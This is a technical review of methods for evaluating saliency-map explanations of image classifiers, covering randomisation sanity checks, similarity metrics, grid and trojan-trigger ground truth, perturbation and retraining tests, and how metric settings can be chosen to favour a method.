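Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. In one case, where the network estimated a child's age from X-rays of bones, the maps for the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those for a network with completely random weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, and its maps also stayed the same when the weights were random.

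For gradient times input, the outline remains partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel value. The background of a handwritten digit is black, with a pixel value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. Only the digit can receive relevance, so the map will show its shape even if the network's weights are random.

The researchers also studied a network with one small filter, which it applies at every position before adding up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions gave a positive result. In a uniform area, either all of them did or none did, so the gradient is the same throughout. The pattern is different at an edge, so the edge shows up in the saliency map even if the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

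### Different measures give different verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways: rank correlation with the signs of the scores, rank correlation without them, a correlation based on the direction of edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four gave values near zero. This establishes what to expect from unrelated pictures, but not from two maps that share only the edges of the same photograph. *GNN-VIEW* provides that second baseline by comparing random models with each other.

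Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether the attribution values keep their signs. When the researchers randomised the top layers of Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once for signed values. For absolute values it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several more steps of randomisation. An author who publishes maps of absolute values should therefore run the test on absolute values.

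Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high, as it did for guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, so two maps can look similar patch by patch even if their rankings of the regions differ.

Noise has the opposite effect. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to the part of SSIM that depends on the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ between patches of maps $A$ and $B$:

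$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the expression is about 0.01, close to the best possible result. A method that returned fresh noise for every image would pass the test easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be one reason gradient maps do so well.

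Noise doesn't raise the difference $d$ in this way. It would give the fox's tail an excess of about zero for both the real network and the random one, so $d$ would also be about zero. This is a good reason to rerun the class statistic and not just measure how much the maps change.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) adds random noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them. The similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging left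 much of the noise in place.

A table in *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how far the measures can disagree. It compares six methods' maps for 28 images before and after all the weights of a vision transformer were randomised. The maps from five methods hardly changed by cosine similarity (0.86 to 1.00), but the maps from all six changed almost completely by rank correlation (−0.16 to 0.16). Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, a map with scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 and another with 13, 12, 11 and 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their rankings are reversed.

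The paper calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive of the six methods on all four of its measures, but its numbers support this on only two of the measures. On one of the other two, 22.5% of the highest-scoring tenth of the image stayed the same for integrated gradients, more than for four of the other five methods and well above the 10% expected by chance.

### What randomisation leaves in place

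Even a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised, as Binder and colleagues demonstrated with VGG-16. They kept the weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't use it, whatever their weights.

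Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose two regions activate the same number of units, but the activations in one are at least five times as large. If the next layer has random weights and the stronger region's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives the weaker region at most about a 6% chance of contributing more.

Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. The output is then roughly the sum of a part that depends on the layer's weights and a part that doesn't. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the maps hardly changed. Papers that use this control should therefore report the randomised network's accuracy. If it still classifies images better than chance, similar maps may be correct.

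Binder and colleagues started from two kinds of test that disagreed. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods when the weights were random, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's score. They conclude that randomisation should only be used to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank methods. Binder and some of his co-authors helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have a stake in the question. But anyone can check the argument about noise from the formula, and the researchers accept that changing the model should change the explanation.

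Hedström and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, proposed a test that avoids both partial randomisation and similarity measures. Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights and compares the complexity of the maps before and after:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall in bin $i$ of a histogram. If the original scores fall into four bins in shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the complexity is 0.59. If the shares for the random network are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, its complexity is 1.33, so $q$ is about 1.27. An edge detector gives the same map for both networks, so its $q$ is zero.

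The test assumes that a random network should have more complex maps. The histogram doesn't record where the scores lie, so a method could depend heavily on the weights and still get a score of zero if its maps moved without changing their mix of high and low scores. For the same reason, a high $q$ doesn't mean that the original map marked the right region.

### The choice of photographs

A network with random weights can also give a sensible map because the image contains little else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this point about the handwritten digits, where the digit is the only thing in the picture. If a random network responds to anything, it responds to the digit, which the trained network should also use. Many ImageNet photographs similarly have one object in the centre. Similar maps for the two networks could then come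 from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

To separate these explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both.

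They also made pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on the pairs was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation marked only the relevant picture for this network, but it marked both pictures for a random network and for a network that wasn't trained on the pairs.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They rest on example maps rather than measured similarities, so they don't show how often the method is right. They also don't validate a published figure that uses the method on photographs of single, centred objects, where the maps may look the same for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they examined pass it on suitable tasks.

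The images for the controls should therefore include photographs with two objects, or with the object away from the centre. The results can also vary with the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified responded to random weights. According to Binder and colleagues, it also found that the same method could perform very differently when the model and the task changed.

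### Current use of the tests

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly treat randomisation as a minimum requirement but do not agree on how to do it. Dembinsky and colleagues list it among the measures of fidelity, their term for faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting explanations, calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues had asked for something close to this, and Adebayo and colleagues had called the tests "sanity checks".

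Some papers use the revised tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT. Others still randomise from the top. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16, citing Binder and colleagues' objections and describing the test as complementary. For SplitLRP, one of its own methods, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00. The intact lower layers would explain some similarity, but a value this high means that the layers that turn visual features into a class had almost no effect on the ranking of pixels.

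*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten randomly selected layers and measured how far the correlation between the maps fell. It used 32 images per seed from a collection of pet photographs, on which its explanations had scored best, so the results may be better than they would be on other images. The researchers also shuffled the pixels of the test images and expected the maps to change. That control can reveal a method that ignores the image, such as a centred blob, but not one that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, because its output would change too.

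### Maps for the wrong class

A method may depend on the network's weights without distinguishing between classes. Its map for "greyhound" would mark whatever the network responds to, such as the dog and the book together, and its map for any other class would look much the same. Comparing the map with one for a wrong class can reveal this fault, which randomizing the weights can't. Attention rollout always fails this test because it gives every class the same map.

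Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested six methods from the Grad-CAM family by comparing the maps for the two classes that a network scored highest on each image. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how many of these pixels the two maps shared. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of them. By the researchers' lenient standard, a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. The table shows the results on correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

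| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every method passed on DenseNet when the researchers took the maps from the network's last convolutional layer, but only Score-CAM and CASE passed when they took them from the final normalisation layer. Two authors who both say they used "Grad-CAM on DenseNet" could therefore have maps with quite different properties.

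A large overlap doesn't always indicate a fault. The two highest-scoring classes are often similar, and in a photograph of one dog, the evidence for both "terrier" and "poodle" may lie on its head. Grad-CAM's grid on a standard ResNet also has only 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of pixels covers about two and a half cells, and a single shared peak produces a large overlap. The result is clearer if the wrong class has little in common with the right one, or if the photograph contains both objects.

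CASE, the researchers' own method, is designed to reduce overlap by removing the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes most often confused with it. When the researchers masked the top 5% of pixels, masking those chosen by CASE did not in general lower the network's confidence more than masking those chosen by the other methods. On VGG, masking the pixels chosen by LayerCAM and Score-CAM lowered it significantly more. A map can therefore be specific to a class without marking the regions that matter most to the prediction.

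The paper's examples and statistics also conflict on Score-CAM with ResNet. Williamson and colleagues conclude from a figure with three photographs that its maps for the two classes are visually indistinct, yet Score-CAM passed their test with p < 0.0001. The three photographs may be unusual, or the test may detect differences too small for a reader to see.

The *Random Logit* test uses SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for another class. The study of satellite and aerial images also uses this test. A noisy method has the same advantage here as in the weight test. An author can avoid this advantage by computing the class statistic for the wrong class, as in the last row of the fox table.

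### Grids with disconnected photographs

The controls so far test whether a map changes when it should. They don't establish that it marks the right place, because nobody knows which parts of an image an ordinary network relies on. An experimenter can plant ground truth by building the model or the data so that part of the answer is known in advance.

Rao and colleagues did this with their two-by-two grids of photographs, where the localisation score measures how much relevance falls in the target's cell. In a version called DiFull, the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own classifier. The classifier's score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any relevance on them is an error.

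They also put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell. A method that marks everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, would highlight both photographs. Grad-CAM could do this if an experimenter applied it to the whole grid. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 for the top-left dog, 4 for the bottom-right dog and 0 for the other two photographs. The gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, because only that cell can affect the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get a weight of 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. Both dogs get a value of 1, so half of the relevance falls on the bottom-right dog, which had no influence on the score.

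The grids also remove the advantage of a centred blob, which would cover all four photographs equally and get a localisation score of 0.25. An edge detector would get about the same on average.

Passing this test shows only that a method assigns no relevance to disconnected photographs. The plain gradient passes by definition, because it is exactly zero wherever a pixel can't affect the score, even if it ranks the pixels inside the correct photograph poorly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that networks don't normally disconnect parts of the image from the classifier. They also built DiPart, a more natural version in which the classifier for one photograph can still receive some information from neighbouring photographs, but there the experimenter can't be certain that relevance near a border is wrong.

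### Trojan triggers

You can also plant an answer by training a network to give a certain output whenever a small pattern appears in the image. Such a network is called a trojan, and the pattern is its trigger. If the trigger changes the prediction, a faithful map should mark the trigger.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues used trojans to test 16 explanation methods from the Captum library. For each image, they made a mask with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and measured the average absolute difference between the mask and each method's map. They measured the same difference for an edge detector and for a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but only one, a simple occlusion method from a decade earlier, consistently beat the blank map.

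This result is less bad than it sounds, because the distance penalises faint relevance over a large area. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, the blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map with a score of 1 on the whole trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has a larger error, 0.048, although any reader would see the trigger at once. A map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would have a smaller error than the blank map. A ranking measure, such as the share of the highest-scoring 4% of pixels that lie on the trigger, would be closer to what a reader sees in the map.

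The mask also covers the whole trigger, although the network may need only part of it. Triggers are usually compact and have a strong effect, so a method that finds them could still miss natural shortcuts, which can be weak or spread over the image, like the water around a boat.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Unlike an experimenter who planted a feature, a user inspecting a new model doesn't know what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used partly artificial data to train networks that verifiably relied on planted shortcuts. They found saliency methods and two other kinds of explanation ineffective at revealing a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect. The explanations did especially badly when the shortcut was something other than a visible object, such as background blur. A saliency map can mark the background, but it can't show that the network relied on the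 blur.

They also found that saliency maps could suggest reliance on a shortcut in networks that didn't use it. If one network in five uses a particular shortcut, and the maps suggest it for 90% of those networks and 30% of the others, then only 43% of the networks whose maps suggest the shortcut use it. An author who plants a shortcut to test a method should therefore also train a network on data in which the planted feature is equally common in every class, and count how often the maps highlight it there.

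## Changing the image to see whether the highlighted region matters

Planting a shortcut requires training a special network, but a perturbation test can be run on an existing network. The experimenter alters the regions that a saliency map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. If the network relied on those regions, the score should fall faster than when the experimenter alters randomly chosen regions.

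### Removing regions in the order of the map

The experimenter divides the image into regions, often small squares, and ranks them by relevance. The next steps are to remove the top region, run the altered image through the network and record the class score, then remove the second region as well, and so on for $I$ steps. Lapuschkin and colleagues summarised the results as an area:

$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

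Here $f(x)$ is the score of the original image and $f(x^{(i)})$ is the score after $i$ removals. A larger $A$ means the score fell sooner.

Suppose a network assigns "greyhound" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph, and an experimenter divides the whole image into five regions and removes them one at a time. The table shows the probability after each removal for three different orders.

| Order of removal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | $A$ |
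|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance first | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Lowest relevance first | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the drops from 0.90 are 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.64. Even the worst order has a positive area, because the score always drops sharply once the whole image is gone. The 0.64 therefore means little unless compared with the 0.43 for random order, which should be an average over many random orders.

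The formula also varies between papers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) gives a common version, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), that divides by the number of steps plus one. Under this version, the first row would score 3.20/6, or 0.53.

For the Fisher vector classifier of the PASCAL VOC study, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the numerical descriptions of small patches instead of the pixels. They worried that a blurred area could resemble sky, water or cloth, and so count as evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person, while random colours would create sharp edges. They drew the replacement descriptions from a statistical model of typical patches. In each image they replaced 10,000 descriptions out of 69,000 on average, in batches of 100, and repeated this five times for each of 5,774 correct detections.

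They also used the test to choose a version of relevance propagation, then made all their maps with it. Its area probably makes it look slightly better than it is, because they chose it on the same data, but choosing among a few versions is unlikely to explain its whole lead over random order.

### Deletion and insertion

Many papers report the area under the curve instead of the area over it. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve when the most relevant pixels are removed first, so lower is better. In the greyhound example it is roughly the mean of the five probabilities, 0.26 for the map's order and 0.47 for random order. For the *insertion* score, the experimenter starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

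A faithful map can score differently on the deletion and insertion tests. Of the two goldfinch networks with identical maps, one needs either the head or the wing, and the other needs both. Removing the head hardly changes the first network's score, but adding the head to a blank image restores the score at once. The map therefore looks poor at the start of the deletion test and excellent in the insertion test. For the second network, removing the head makes the score collapse, and adding the head alone to a blank image doesn't raise it, so the deletion and insertion curves would distinguish the two networks.

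### The altered image may be unlike anything the network has seen

Covering parts of a photograph with black squares removes information, but it also makes the picture unfamiliar, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, so most of the original network's failure came from their unfamiliar appearance.

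Removing parts of an image in random order also makes it look unnatural, so comparing a map with this baseline removes part of the problem. But random removal leaves scattered specks, while removal guided by a Grad-CAM map leaves one large hole, and one may disrupt the network more than the other. A closer control would remove the regions ranked highest in a different photograph's map, which leaves similar holes in places chosen without reference to the image being tested.

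### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a network should learn from altered images before being tested on them. Their procedure, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks are then trained from scratch on the altered images. If the maps rank the informative pixels highest, these networks should be much less accurate. The researchers tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each combination of method, collection and percentage, or 1,350 in total.

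Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging the squared maps and VarGrad by taking the variance of the maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

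One objection is that ROAR tests retrained networks, while the maps explain the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a copyright tag, and a faithful map marks the tag. Once ROAR has removed the tag, the new networks learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores badly. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR reveals more about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. They expect redundant features to show up as a sudden fall in accuracy when more pixels are removed.

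Their demonstration on artificial data has the same ambiguity. They generated cases with 16 measurements, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative measurements first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking looked good, but with retraining it held until only the four informative measurements were left. Hooker and colleagues treat the quick fall without retraining as an error of the test. However, their formula adds a common disturbance to all 16 measurements, so a linear model can use the other 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Removing those 12 therefore takes away measurements that the fitted model uses, even though a new model could predict the label without them.

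The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls class information leakage. If a map traces a horse, replacing its highest-scoring pixels with grey leaves a grey silhouette that a new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high even though the map found the horse.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the results became similar when the researchers smoothed their method's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind. A likely reason is that when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still reveal the missing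 colour and texture, whereas removing the area highlighted by a smooth map takes out a whole ear or wheel.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced *remove and debias* (ROAD), which replaces removed pixels less conspicuously. It estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. For example, suppose a row is missing two adjacent pixels between pixels of brightness 100 and 160. If each missing pixel must equal the mean of its two neighbours, the values are 120 and 140.

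The researchers trained a separate model to tell original pixels from replacements, which was much harder than when the replacements were a fixed colour. On CIFAR-10, with eight explanation methods, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough that the researchers dropped the retraining. Without it, the test takes much less computation and measures the network that the maps explain.

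But a replacement that blends in may also restore what the experimenter wanted to remove. A small patch from the middle of a greyhound's plain grey coat would come back almost unchanged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps, and an experiment in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) suggests how large this bias can be. Of the eight methods compared on ImageNet, SmoothGrad had the worst ROAD score, 0.447 (lower is better). Blurring its maps lowered the score to 0.185, which would have put it third. Blurring may improve a map by suppressing noise, but the change is so large that a comparison between a sharp method and a smooth one may mostly measure their sharpness.

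### Hiding patches from a transformer

In a vision transformer, an experimenter can hide an image patch without painting over it, which avoids adding a replacement colour that the network could process as image content. *Attention masking* sets the other patches' attention to the hidden patch to zero. If a patch divides its attention among three others in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first rescales the other two shares to 0.6 and 0.4.

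The technique works only for transformers and only on whole patches. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since a network that always received every patch in training may behave oddly when half of them are missing.

### A comparison on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of removing image patches on the same transformer, which classifies MRI scans of a breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 116 test scans and seven explanation methods. To remove a patch, they painted it black or white with values outside the normal range, filled it with the scan's own minimum intensity, or masked the attention. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, recorded the model's confidence, and averaged the area under the confidence curve over the three classes. The table gives deletion scores for four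 methods that explain a specific class.

| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355, a difference well within the margin of error. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM's score barely changed between the two tests, so reporting it without the random-order score would have hidden that only attention masking could detect a difference.

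If the model's output no longer depended on the scan, its average confidence over the three classes would be one third. The scores for black patches are all just above that, which suggests that the first few black patches disrupted the output wherever they were placed.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but their numbers support this only weakly for the best methods. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention with gradients, took the first two places every time and were never more than 0.010 apart. The kind of removal had a larger effect on whether a method beat random order. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with attention masking. It also scored worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns, although its inventors designed it to be more faithful than Grad-CAM.

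The researchers prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more. A wide gap between methods means that the test responds to the order of removal, but the resulting ranking may still be wrong, since a test could separate methods clearly by how smooth their saliency maps are.

Methods that explain a specific class also have an advantage over those that use attention alone. To measure this advantage, the researchers averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for one class wouldn't cancel evidence against another. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from being given a class to explain, though the averaging may also have harmed its maps in other ways.

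The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In a malignant scan, the class-specific methods all marked the lesion, yet their average deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to above 0.41. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout gave noticeably different maps, yet their average scores were equal. This compares maps from two scans with averages over 116, so the maps in the figure may have had scores far from the average. The model also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate model.

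### Scores that disagree with one another

Even if a method's average score is reliable, the score of a single map may not be. Tomsett and colleagues studied this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, four explanation methods and an edge detector. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where several raters score the same people and researchers check whether the raters agree. In their version each image is a rater, and the question is whether all the images rank the explanation methods in the same order. The measure of agreement is

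$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. If every image gives the same ranking, $\alpha$ is 1, and if the rankings are random, it is about 0.

They compared AOPC with *faithfulness correlation*, which alters one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting change in the output. They found that such scores can be unreliable for single maps and depend on details such as whether the replacement is the mean colour or a random one. They also found that the two scores did not measure the same thing. An author who uses a perturbation score to pick the "best, median and worst" maps of a class may be sorting them largely by noise. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the same kind of reliability check to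 their own new scores and remarked that few others had tested metrics this way.

Vandersmissen and Oramas report that insertion and deletion scores conflict. For each of their eight methods, they correlated the two scores across images, after aligning the scales so that higher was better on both. The correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.64, and they conclude that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways.

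Differences in the network's confidence could produce much of the negative correlation. An image that the network classifies with 95% confidence tends to have a large area under both curves, whatever the map looks like, and a large area counts as good for insertion but bad for deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas also scored the true class of every image, including the roughly one quarter that the network had misclassified, and those images would tend to have small areas under both curves. Their comparison between methods is better evidence of a conflict between insertion and deletion. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, did better at insertion, while those with fine-grained maps, such as integrated gradients, did better at deletion.

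The maps that score best also may not be the ones that help people most. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had 166 graduates in information technology estimate a classifier's accuracy from maps made by Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Grad-CAM helped them most, but guided backpropagation scored best overall on mathematical measures of fidelity, robustness, complexity and localisation. Guided backpropagation's maps also stayed the same in Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three methods.

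### Settings that favour a method

A perturbation test has many settings and no known right answer, so an author can choose the settings that make a method win. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) examines how far this choice can favour a method. It compares layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates the contribution of each part of an input by hiding many combinations of parts. The comparison covers 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice. These combine three step sizes (the number of pixels removed at a time), three replacements for the removed pixels (two kinds of noise and a blur), and the choice of whether to normalise the maps first.

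On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement reordered the methods. With uniform noise, gradients ranked first with a deletion score of 20.23 (lower is better) and relevance propagation ranked last with 25.19. With blur, relevance propagation ranked first with 19.31 and gradients second with 22.96. On small chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first under some settings.

| Settings chosen to favour | Relevance propagation | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
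|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of these wins are narrow. In the last row, with 500 images, KernelSHAP beat gradients by only 0.40. On ImageNet, gradients stayed in first place whatever settings the researchers chose. They could only narrow the gap, for instance to 74.21 against 74.66.

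An author can still mislead readers by reporting only the comparison that a method wins, much like choosing only favorable example images. If three methods are equally good and the winner in each of 18 settings is random, any given method wins at least once with a probability of $1-(2/3)^{18}$, or 99.9%. Results from real settings are related, but even if the 18 settings amounted to only four independent tries, the probability would still be 80%.

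As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. Across their four datasets, relevance propagation had a mean rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41, where lower is better. With standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31, the first two are practically tied. The average is harder to manipulate than a single score, but the author still chooses which settings to include. Including three strengths of blur, for example, counts blur three times. Testing every setting also multiplies the computing time, which is one reason authors usually report only one.

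### Editing one kind of segment across a class

A perturbation curve tests how a map ranks all the regions of an image. A claim about a class usually concerns one thing, such as the water around boats, and an experimenter can test it by editing that thing in every image of the class. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, proposed a way to do this for many segments at once. A segmentation model divides each image into named segments. The procedure edits one segment at a time, runs the edited image through the classifier and records whether the predicted class has changed. The count for a label $l$ is

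$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{segment } j \text{ of image } x \text{ has label } l \text{ and editing it changes the class}\big]$$

This procedure doesn't use saliency maps, so its results can confirm or contradict them. Unlike a saliency map, it can also show which property of a segment matters. Hinns and Martens trained a network on handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit. Changing the background colour changed the prediction for every image.

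Blurring one segment at a time in photographs of people climbing changed some of the network's predictions, and rock accounted for 46.2% of those changes. This is a share of changed predictions, not of images, so it doesn't show how often the network needed the rock. Rock could also rank first simply because nearly every climbing photograph contains some. The network's accuracy fell from 99.43% on the training photographs to 21.41% on test photographs of the same six actions in other settings, which is better evidence that it relied on the setting.

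One study tested an ImageNet network on pictures of rowing boats by having an image generator replace the water with grass. The prediction changed for 68.8% of the segments labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". The network may rely on water less than these rates suggest, because the added grass may itself be evidence for another class. The generator also made unwanted changes, such as altering the faces of the people in the boat and putting text on the grass in one picture. Repainting the water as different water would show how many predictions change because of the repainting alone.

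Hinns and Martens describe their explanations as always faithful, because the classifier does give the edited image a different class. As with black squares, though, this doesn't show whether the class changed because the segment was gone or because the edit looked strange.

In a fourth experiment, they added watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs (5% of all the training images) used to train a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras. The table shows their results for the watermark and for trees.

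| Segment | Editing it changed the class, as a share of all images | As a share of images where the model found it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |

The watermark came last of the seven segments in the first ranking. It came first in the second, but only by a small margin, since banners, which nobody had planted, reached 23.8%. The ranking included segments that appeared in as few as 20 images, where a single image changes the figure by five percentage points. The researchers also painted over the watermarks but only blurred most other segments, including trees, which may still be recognizable when blurred.

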